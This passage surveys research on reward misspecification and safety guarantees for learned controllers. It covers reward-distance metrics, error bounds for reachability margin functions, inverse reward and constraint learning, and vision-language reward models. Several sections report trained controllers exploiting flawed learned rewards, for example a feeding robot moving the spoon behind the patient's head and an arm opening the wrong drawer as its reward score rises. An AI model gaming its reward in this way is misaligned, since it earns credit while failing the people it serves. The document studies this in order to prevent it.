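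For systems with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. If r̂ ranks controller B at least as high as controller A, the true return lost by switching from A to B, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst controllers' true returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. There is always some such pair for which this loss is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC satisfies neither of these bounds, and it can be positive for two rewards that rank all controllers identically.

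The theorems do not establish which STARC distance is best in practice or how large the constants are. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance otherwise computed the same way. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. They got about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, although the estimates ranked four altered rewards in the expected order. One version of STARC runs from 0 to 1, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so one would expect a distance of about 0.5 from a reward function chosen at random.

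Even a perfect distance of this kind would predict only regret. Regret is an average over runs, so, like an expected cost, it can stay low despite an occasional crash.

### Errors in a margin function

Errors in the margin function l do not add up over a run, because the run's score is its smallest margin. Suppose the analyst uses a function l̂ that differs from l by at most ε in every state. At the moment of a run when l is smallest, l̂ is at most ε higher, so the run's score under l̂ exceeds its score under l by at most ε. Exchanging l and l̂ gives the same limit in the other direction. If no run's score moves by more than ε, neither does the best score that a controller can guarantee against the disturbance:

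|V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε

Here V̂ is the safety value function computed from l̂. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) and does not grow with the length of the run.

The analyst can therefore restore the guarantee by keeping only the states in which V̂ is at least ε, since V is then at least 0. The controller computed from l̂ is also safe from these states, because it keeps l̂ at or above ε for the whole run, so l never falls below 0. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) states the general fact behind this, that a system can remain for ever within any level set on the safe side of V. If a map places the wall up to 1.5 metres too far away, the car needs 41.5 metres on the map to stop from 20 m/s, and the lorry with half the braking power needs 81.5. The correction adds 1.5 metres for both vehicles, although the lorry brakes for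 twice as long. If the map was right, some safe states are lost, but only ones in which V is below 2ε.

Errors in solving the equation for V do grow with time. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound the error of a neural network that approximates V by

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

where ε₁ is the largest error in the margin at the final time T, ε₂ is the largest amount by which the network violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and T − t is the remaining time. With ε₁ = 0.5 metres and ε₂ = 0.1 metres per second, the bound is 0.9 metres over 4 seconds and 6.5 metres over a minute. Solanki and colleagues warn that a low mean violation can conceal regions where it is high, so they also train the network to reduce the largest violation in each batch of samples.

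### Uniform accuracy at the boundary of failure

The correction by ε requires an error bound that holds everywhere, and a margin function learned from data rarely has one. Suppose a trailer is parked across the road at an unusual angle, and l̂ gives a margin of 30 metres where the true margin is negative. Then ε is more than 30 metres, though the mean error might be only a few centimetres, and a car that kept V̂ above 30 metres could hardly drive anywhere. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, describe a similar problem for networks that approximate V for many arrangements of obstacles. The network's errors can be too high or too low, so in rare arrangements it labels unsafe states as safe without any warning. They designed their model so that the remaining errors are cautious ones.

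Sampling can estimate a correction when no bound is known. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) simulate the controller induced by a learned V̂ from many starting states, find the highest V̂ among the starting states that lead to failure, and keep only the states above that level. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres, and they deliberately trained the network too briefly. With 75,683 sampled states in each round, the level was 0.37 metres. The method guarantees, with near certainty, that at most one in 1,000 of the remaining states is unsafe. This guarantee is again about an average, and an optimiser could lead the car into the remaining unsafe states. The simulations also use l to decide which runs fail, so they can correct errors in V̂ but not in l.

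A small error in V can also shift the edge of the safe set a long way where V is nearly flat, because the shift is roughly the error divided by the slope of V. For the car, V = d − v²/10, which is steep in v at high speeds and nearly flat at low ones. Forty metres from the wall, overstating V by 1 metre raises the highest speed that counts as safe from 20 to 20.2 m/s. Ten centimetres from the wall, it raises that speed from 1 to 3.3 m/s. The shift also depends on the choice of l. Using d³ instead of d leaves the exact safe set unchanged, but an error of 0.001 then shifts its edge by 10 centimetres instead of a millimetre.

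V can be constant over a large region. Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in the air, is committed to flying between two masts with 2 metres to spare on each side. The smallest margin occurs at the masts, so V is 2 along the whole approach. If ε is 2.5, the correction may discard the whole approach. If the gap is too narrow and V is −2, an uncorrected error of 2.5 makes the whole approach appear safe.

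For safety, it is enough that l̂ is at most ε at every point on the boundary of the failure set, where l is 0. Suppose the car starts outside the failure set, in a state where V̂ is greater than ε, and follows the controller computed from l̂. That controller keeps l̂ above ε throughout the run, so the car never reaches the boundary. Since the car moves continuously, it cannot enter the failure set without crossing that boundary. This argument requires accurate knowledge of the state and the dynamics, but it allows any error in l̂ away from the boundary. Underestimates can only make the controller more cautious than necessary.

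Safety therefore requires a uniform limit on how far l̂ overstates the margin at the boundary of failure. A low average error is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A margin function that is 5 metres too low everywhere has a mean error of 5 metres and keeps the car safe. One that is 100 metres too high in a single state out of 10,000 has a mean error of 1 centimetre, but the car can crash if that state is at the wall. The requirement on a reward function is stricter, because its crash penalty must be right along the whole boundary and also outweigh the errors that accumulate elsewhere.

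## What goes wrong when the reward is learned

An engineer who cannot write an accurate reward function may still be able to drive a car well, or to tell good driving from bad. Reward learning fits a reward function to such demonstrations or judgments, and this function replaces the handwritten one in training. The fitted function's accuracy depends on the data and on an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

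### Fitting a reward to demonstrations or comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would account for it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the common version, which has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a family of reward functions with adjustable numbers θ, such as a penalty for speed and a penalty for being close to the wall.
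2. She chooses a model of the demonstrator. The usual one, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes better actions more likely but allows mistakes:

P(a | s, θ) = exp Q(s, a, θ) / Σ exp Q(s, b, θ)

Here Q(s, a, θ) is the return that a person with reward θ expects after taking action a in state s, and the sum covers every available action b.

3. People demonstrate the task, and the software records each state and action.
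4. An algorithm finds the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

For example, if a driver brakes on nine of ten visits to the same state and coasts on the tenth, the best-fitting return for braking is about 2.2 (ln 9) higher than for coasting.

*Preference learning* needs only comparisons. A person watches two recorded runs, A and B, and chooses the better one. The *Bradley–Terry* formula turns the total rewards R(A) and R(B) into the probability of each answer:

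P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If B's total is 2 points higher, the formula predicts that people will choose B 88% of the time. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe the standard procedure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A neural network assigns a reward to each step, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a controller to maximise the network's output.

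### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Two different rewards can predict the same drive. Suppose every demonstration starts 110 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the driver brakes at a constant 2 m/s² and stops 10 metres short. She may want to arrive quickly but keep 10 metres from the wall, braking harder than 2 m/s² only if the wall forces her to. Or she may like low speeds, dislike braking harder than 2 m/s² and not care about the wall.

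The two rewards lead to different driving when the car starts 60 metres from the wall. A controller trained on the first reward brakes at 4 m/s² and again stops 10 metres short, while one trained on the second still brakes at 2 m/s² and hits the wall at almost 13 m/s. On an open road, the first controller keeps going and the second stops in its lane. One demonstration from 60 metres would help to choose between the two rewards, but a thousand more from 110 metres would not.

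A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Hong and colleagues assume identifiability in their theorems and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

Preferences between runs of equal length cannot determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount. The constant matters once runs can differ in length. Suppose the learned reward is −1 for each step of ordinary driving and −50 for a crash, which ends the run. Without discounting, a car with 100 steps left to drive then scores higher by crashing immediately (−50) than by finishing the drive (−100).

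*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a similar gap with a simulation called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. This map has no lava, so the reward for lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there. On a test map where 5% of the squares are lava, a robot that maximises the written reward may drive through the lava.

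### Features that merely accompany success

Tien and colleagues tested whether a large set of preferences prevents such errors. They simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch a patient's itch. For each task, they recorded 324 runs of varying quality by making an expert controller act randomly part of the time. They used the true reward to judge all 52,326 pairs of runs, so the preferences contained no human error.

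The learned rewards predicted preferences between new runs accurately, but the controllers trained on them did badly:

| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, these controllers scored higher on the learned reward than the controllers trained on the true reward did. The training algorithm had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

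In almost all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth shrank together with the *signed* difference in position, which becomes negative behind the head. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint rotation was weakly correlated with high reward. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than in any recorded run, so even a small weight on speed added a lot of learned reward.

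Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching controller but did not help with feeding, where the reward network had misused a relevant input. Hiding a relevant input from the reward network was worse. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward had led to 97% success, success fell to 4% when the network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed only reward learning.

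Tien and colleagues also simulated people who sometimes choose the worse run, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong and accuracy on new preferences stayed high, but the trained controllers did much worse. On the recorded feeding runs, the reward learned from these noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On runs from the trained controllers, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

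Preference learning does not always fail this way. In a fourth simulation, a two-legged robot has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 preferences or more, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse controller.

### A wrong model of the person

Suppose a driver believes that her brakes can slow her car by 6 m/s each second, when the true figure is 5. Driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, she starts braking 33 metres away and hits it at about 8 m/s. An algorithm that assumes she knows how well her brakes work would infer that she accepts such a collision.

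Hong and colleagues asked how much error in the learned reward can result from a small error in the model of the person. They measured the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. Their first theorem applies to any system with continuous actions, any model of the person and any set of demonstrations. It shows that, however small the limit on the divergence, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every state but for whom the squared error in θ exceeds half its maximum.

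Hong and colleagues' example of how this can happen also works for a brake pedal. Suppose a driver can press the pedal by any amount from 0 to 1. She prefers gentle braking but has an odd habit of pressing the pedal to almost exactly 1. This tiny range has a very high probability density but almost no total probability, so the habit barely changes the divergence. If the only demonstration falls in that range, the algorithm infers that she prefers hard braking. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the proof chooses the person's habits to match the actions that appear in the data.

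Their second theorem gives conditions that rule this out:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward, θ* the true one, E the average over possible sets of demonstrations and D the average KL divergence in the states that the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of every action's probability to curve downwards by at least c as θ changes. An action that has become less likely as θ rises therefore cannot become more likely again. The assumption fails if moving up is the best action for low and high values of θ but not for values in between, which Hong and colleagues show can happen even on a grid of nine squares.

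The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to the divergence D. With c = 2 and D = 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1, and halving that limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control, undervalued later rewards or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. These players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The results were encouraging because the error in the inferred reward fell, without sudden jumps, as the assumed model came closer to how people actually played. However, each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and real rewards usually have many more.

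A small error in θ still does not guarantee safe behaviour. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the performance of the resulting controller because, in some environments, the dynamics amplify even small differences between rewards. Their bounds on D can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.98, the bound is 500.

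### A wrong list of the person's options

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with the alternatives, so the algorithm needs an accurate list of those alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she has not noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers to pay more.

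An algorithm can infer the opposite of a person's true reward if it is wrong about which options she had. Suppose a driver's brakes have partly failed, so that she can hit a wall at either 6 or 8 m/s, and she chooses 6. Two rewards are equally likely beforehand: −1 or +1 for each metre per second of impact speed. With the correct options, her choice favours the negative reward by about 7 to 1. If the algorithm instead assumes that the brakes worked and she could have hit the wall at 6, 3 or 0 m/s, she appears to have chosen the hardest impact, which favours the positive reward by about 400 to 1.

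Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch on four small simulated maps with lava. The kinds differed in whether the person's best option was really available to her and in how the assumed options overlapped with the real ones. They measured regret against a robot that knew the correct options. Median regret was zero in all five kinds, and mean regret was between −0.04 and 0.23 in four of them. The fifth had a mean of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In this kind, the best option exists only on the algorithm's assumed list, and each list contains options missing from the other. The person's choice can then be the worst on the assumed list, as in the brake example.

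Some mismatches cancel out on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two lists. If the robot does worse when it assumes the second list but the first is correct, it does better by the same amount when it makes the reverse mistake. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a person considered too many options may be safer than assuming too few, but this does not always work. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the algorithm assumed the person also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The regret was still 0.67. The lists of options were mostly random, so the averages do not show how often real people and algorithms disagree in the harmful way.

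### Rewards scored by vision-language models

The experiments from 2017 to 2022 used small simulations and simple learned rewards. Robotics researchers now also use *vision-language models*, neural networks that take images and text as input, to score a robot's behaviour from video. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, January 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 examples from real robots. Each model received a video and an instruction, and gave a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

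The most accurate model was RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained for the purpose. It was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks and measured success over 20 trials each:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
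|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded runs and the success of the controllers trained with it. They conclude that accuracy on recorded data is a useful guide to how well training will work.

In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues found that a learned reward can miss a particular failure. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer and trained it with scores from a reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training with RoboReward 8B had much the same effect. When they instead used the simulator's own record of whether the task was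 complete as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

The problem carried over to a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The success rate also rose, so a team tracking only that would have missed the problem.

Robometer's overall accuracy concealed how poorly it recognised failures involving the wrong drawer. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

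Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for the best controller under a penalty for departing from the original one:

new probability of a run ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the run's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is large, training makes a type of outcome more common when its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32. If every run had the average score for its type, a β of 0.5 would raise successes to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%.

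This suggests checking the reward before training by running the original controller, labeling the outcomes and seeing whether a harmful outcome scores higher than the runs it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube, and training raised the rate at which it stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. But someone has to name the harmful outcome first, so the check can miss a failure that nobody has thought of.

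Luo and colleagues also changed how the reward was computed. After each simulated run, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer counted as progress. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8% with no loss of success. The method requires a simulator during training and targets only failures that involve moving the wrong object.

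A simpler correction is to raise the confidence threshold for counting a run as a success. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled runs. This works only if the model scores failures lower than successes. On the drawer task, Robometer's recommended threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

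### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as its definition. They assume that she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. With w̃ for the weights she wrote and w for the weights she intended, the assumption is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

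The true return uses the intended weights w, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule combines this model of the designer with a prior, the probability of each w before seeing the written reward, to give the probability of each w after seeing it. In Lavaland, the training map has no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava. The weight on lava can therefore still take any value the prior allowed, including large penalties.

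The exact calculation would require working out the robot's behaviour for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for example by using a sample of such rewards. In their simulations, a robot that combined this approach with cautious planning entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The approach still helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

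Inverse reward design assumes that the algorithm is given the environment the designer had in mind, and that her mistakes follow its formula. The prior must also include a good approximation of the true reward. In the experiments, rewards are weighted sums of measured features. If no weighted sum of these features can separate lava from the target, more calculation will not help. The method produces a probability distribution over rewards, so a verifier would still need a way to turn it into a specification.

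### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A controller that maximises the average of the possible rewards loses the benefit of knowing that they differ. Suppose lava has a 99% chance of being worth +1 and a 1% chance of being worth −100. Its average value is −0.01, so the robot will cross lava to save even a little time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights w₁, w₂, … and choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

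max over ξ of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) lists the total of each measured feature along the route, such as the number of lava squares. If the sample includes the weight of −100, the robot avoids lava whenever another route is less bad.

This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even things that people would like it to find. The result also depends on the choice of zero point for the rewards, because finding the worst case means comparing rewards from different candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results by measuring every reward relative to typical behaviour in the training environment.

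Worst-case planning guarantees that a route's true return is at least its calculated worst case if the true reward is in the sample. But a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a reward whose probability is 1%, and a guaranteed return can still allow an occasional crash.

A verifier could use the same idea with margin functions. Suppose engineers have several candidate functions and know that the true margin is never below the smallest of them. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can use that smallest margin as l, and if a proof shows that it never becomes negative, the true margin never does either. For the car, this means using the map that places the wall nearest. The proof cannot establish that the true margin is never below the smallest candidate, so the engineers need separate evidence for that.

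Another cautious approach is to keep the controller close to the data the reward was learned from. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar states and actions, and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. None of the penalty weights they tried helped, and performance became even worse. They suggest that the controller also exploited errors in the second network.

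### Asking people about informative cases

Active learning is a way to choose which questions to ask people. For the driver who brakes early, one question about the road with a 60-metre start would show whether she cares about the wall. In the ideal case, each answer rules out half of the remaining candidate rewards, so ten correct answers are enough to choose among 1,024 candidates. Wrong answers increase the number of questions needed, and if the true reward is not among the candidates, asking more questions will not identify it.

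Tien and colleagues tried a simple way of collecting new comparisons. They trained a reward and a controller, recorded ten runs from the controller, and added comparisons among these runs and between them and earlier ones. They then updated the reward and the controller, and repeated the process 50 times. The new comparisons covered behaviour the controller had actually learned, so they should have revealed how it exploited errors in the reward. The reward still predicted preferences accurately, and the controller still performed poorly. This does not rule out better ways of choosing comparisons, since their method did not look for the most informative ones.

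Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential for correcting misspecified objectives. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could also ask people which options they had. This would address a mistaken assumption about those options, which more demonstrations might only reinforce.

Answers about particular runs limit the error in other states only if the verifier also has a limit on how quickly the error can change. Suppose engineers check a learned margin function every 2 metres along the wall and find that it is at most 0.3 metres too high. If its error can change by at most 0.5 metres per metre, the function is at most 0.8 metres too high anywhere between those points, and the engineers can use 0.8 metres as the safety correction ε.

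## Learning which states count as failures

A learned reward has to rank every kind of behaviour, which gives it many chances to be wrong. Often an engineer can write the reward for a task and is missing only the limits on how it may be done. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen. You would expect the friend not to break your plates, even if you never mentioned them, but a household robot would have to be given that rule or learn it.

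*Inverse constraint learning* infers such rules from safe demonstrations and a known task reward. When the expert declined behaviour that would have earned more reward, the method assumes that a constraint forbids it.

### A search in two steps

Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a function f over the runs of controller π, where f can be a reward or a constraint cost. Suppose there are K tasks with known rewards r₁ to r_K, and e_k is the expert's controller for task k. The search alternates between two steps:

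inner: for each k, π_k maximises J(π, r_k) subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ

outer: ĉ maximises (1/K) Σ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(e_k, c)] over the candidate constraints c

The inner step trains a controller for each task to earn as much reward as possible while violating the current constraint ĉ by no more than δ. The outer step chooses the constraint that the controllers from all rounds so far violate most, on average, relative to the expert. In practice, it trains a classifier to tell the states that the learned controllers visit from those that the expert visits.

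Suppose the car is rewarded only for covering ground quickly. The first constraint forbids nothing, so the learned controller drives at the wall without braking. The expert brakes in time. The classifier then assigns a high cost to states that only the learned controller visits, and the next controller has to avoid them.

The classifier may also forbid harmless states that the expert had no reason to visit. Suppose a driver starts 100 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and brakes gently, slowing to about 15 m/s by the time she is 60 metres away. A constraint learned from this drive alone could forbid 20 m/s at 60 metres, although the car needs only 40 metres to stop from that speed. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint. If the driver also makes urgent deliveries and brakes late, her data show that the higher speed is allowed.

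Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints found in a single-task search leads to a controller that earns at least the expert's reward. Its expected cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. This proof covers only the demonstrated task, and the search may not have found the true constraint. Their sufficient condition for finding it requires as many distinct expert controllers as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert earns. For a car with 10,000 states and 10 actions, meeting this condition would take 100,000 experts. They regard exact recovery of the constraint as the wrong goal for realistic problems.

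### Why safe demonstrations reveal the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues asked which set of states this search finds when it works perfectly. It may find more than the failure set, because the expert avoids both crashes and states that make a crash unavoidable, such as driving at 20 m/s with 30 metres to go. The expert's behaviour is therefore equally good evidence for forbidding either kind of state.

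Their proof compares two experts who maximise the same reward, one of whom must stay out of the failure set and the other out of the larger unsafe set. A controller that never fails must also stay out of the unsafe set, because entering it leads to failure. The converse holds because the unsafe set includes the failure set. Both experts therefore choose from the same controllers and have the same best ones, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule an expert was following.

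The argument is exact if there is no disturbance, or if the expert rules out failure under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise a demonstration can pass through the unsafe set and still end safely by luck. For example, a driver might stop from 20 m/s within 45 metres on a dry road, although a wet road could have made that impossible. Her recording would be a safe demonstration that includes a state in the unsafe set, which contradicts the classification of that state as unsafe.

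Qadri and colleagues then prove that a single round of an idealised search finds exactly the unsafe set. They assume that the search solves both steps exactly, that the classifier can be any function of the state, and that both the expert and the learned controller maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This bonus, called *entropy regularisation*, gives every permitted run some probability. The unconstrained learned controller then visits every state, while the expert visits every state outside the unsafe set and none inside it. The best classifier is

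ĉ(x) = log( ρ_L(x) / ρ_E(x) )

where ρ_L(x) and ρ_E(x) measure how often the learned controller and the expert visit state x. In the unsafe set, ρ_E is zero and ĉ is infinite. Everywhere else ĉ is finite.

With finite data, a state the expert never enters looks the same as one she rarely enters. If she visits a safe state in one run out of 10,000, 200 demonstrations have a 98% chance of missing it. Careful experts make this worse by keeping well away from the edge of the safe set, where the data matter most. Qadri and colleagues note that many tasks together can provide the coverage that one expert lacks.

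They tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car's state was its two-dimensional position and its heading. One version was agile, and the other could change its speed and direction less than half as much. A disturbance could push either version along both axes. For each version, they trained simulated experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' search. For comparison, they computed the true unsafe sets by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid of 8 million points.

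The learned constraints resembled the computed unsafe sets, and the less agile car had the larger unsafe set. The agile car's unsafe set nearly matched the obstacle. When facing the obstacle, that car can back away at a speed of 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance can push it, while the other car can back away at only 0.1. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier research gave the impression that the method recovers the failure set because it often used agile systems. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have helped, but each one requires training a controller by reinforcement learning in every round.

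### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

Because the search recovers an unsafe set, the result depends on the brakes of the vehicle in the demonstrations. The lorry brakes at only 2.5 m/s², so with enough demonstrations from it, the learned constraint forbids every state in which d is less than v²/5. A car under this constraint may not drive at 20 m/s when it is 60 metres from the wall, although it could stop with 20 metres to spare. At 40 metres, the constraint limits the car to 14 m/s, when it could safely drive at 20. The car stays safe but drives more slowly than it needs to, even if more lorry data is added.

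Conversely, the constraint learned from the car forbids only states in which d is less than v²/10. A lorry doing 20 m/s at 60 metres from the wall satisfies it, but will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes fully from there. A monitor that checked the lorry's state against the car's constraint would raise no alarm until the lorry, still doing 20 m/s, was within 40 metres of the wall.

The car's constraint is still useful if engineers treat the states it forbids as a new failure set and compute a controller for the lorry using the lorry's own dynamics. As the lorry brakes, d − v²/10 falls until the lorry stops, when its value equals the remaining distance to the wall. To keep that value from becoming negative, the lorry has to start braking 80 metres from the wall, the same distance as if the engineers had known where the wall was. Qadri and colleagues make the same point for constraints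 learned from a vehicle so agile that its unsafe set is the failure set.

They expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle to make a less agile one too cautious. But they also assume that every state that is unsafe for the more agile vehicle is unsafe for the less agile one, which implies there should be no extra caution. If the constraint is learned from a car, a lorry that starts in its own safe set can stay there for ever without entering a state the constraint forbids. The lorry would be too cautious only if the constraint also covered states that are safe for it, for instance because the demonstrations missed them.

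Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, removing the dependence on the dynamics by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With the car and the lorry, the result is just the car's constraint, so the method gets no closer to the failure set than the most agile vehicle does. The combined constraint would also omit a real failure if any one of the learned constraints missed it. Learned rewards have a similar remedy. Earlier results show that a reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these results with a method that chooses which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

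### Failures labelled in images

People can also label failures directly. It is hard to write a margin function for spilling sweets from an open bag, but easy to tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such labels instead of a written margin function. The labels describe the failure set, and reachability analysis then computes the unsafe set.

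The method needs a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene responds to a robot's actions. One part compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. Another predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. A classifier l(z) serves as the margin function. Training reduces

average over safe images of max(0, m − l(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, m + l(z))

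where m is a small positive number. This is zero once every safe image scores at least m and every failure image at most −m. Nothing in it makes the score proportional to the distance from failure, so a score of 0.3 does not mean 30 centimetres.

The safety value function then follows almost the same rule as for the car:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max_u E[V(z⁺)] }

Here z⁺ is the next latent state and E is the average over the world model's predictions, whereas the earlier rule assumed the worst disturbance. In one experiment a latent state had 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so a neural network approximates V. The resulting *latent safety filter* overrides a robot's ordinary controller when V for the predicted next state is too low.

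Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car with an obstacle, where they could compute the exact answer. The network that learned from images misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a network with access to the true state, the figures were 1.1% and 0.8%. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety controller avoided it 240 times and the controller using the true state 246 times. When the recordings contained no right turns, the image-based version classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. V reflected the abilities of the vehicle in the data, as a constraint learned from a lorry does.

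In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so failure could not be defined as a collision. In one failing run of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starts, a controller trained with a penalty for toppling blocks still toppled them 36% of the time, and the filter reduced this to 20%. The baseline filter estimated the risk of failure and blocked actions above a chosen limit. Blocks fell in 28% of runs with a limit of 0.1 and in 22% with a limit of 0.05, but at the lower limit the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

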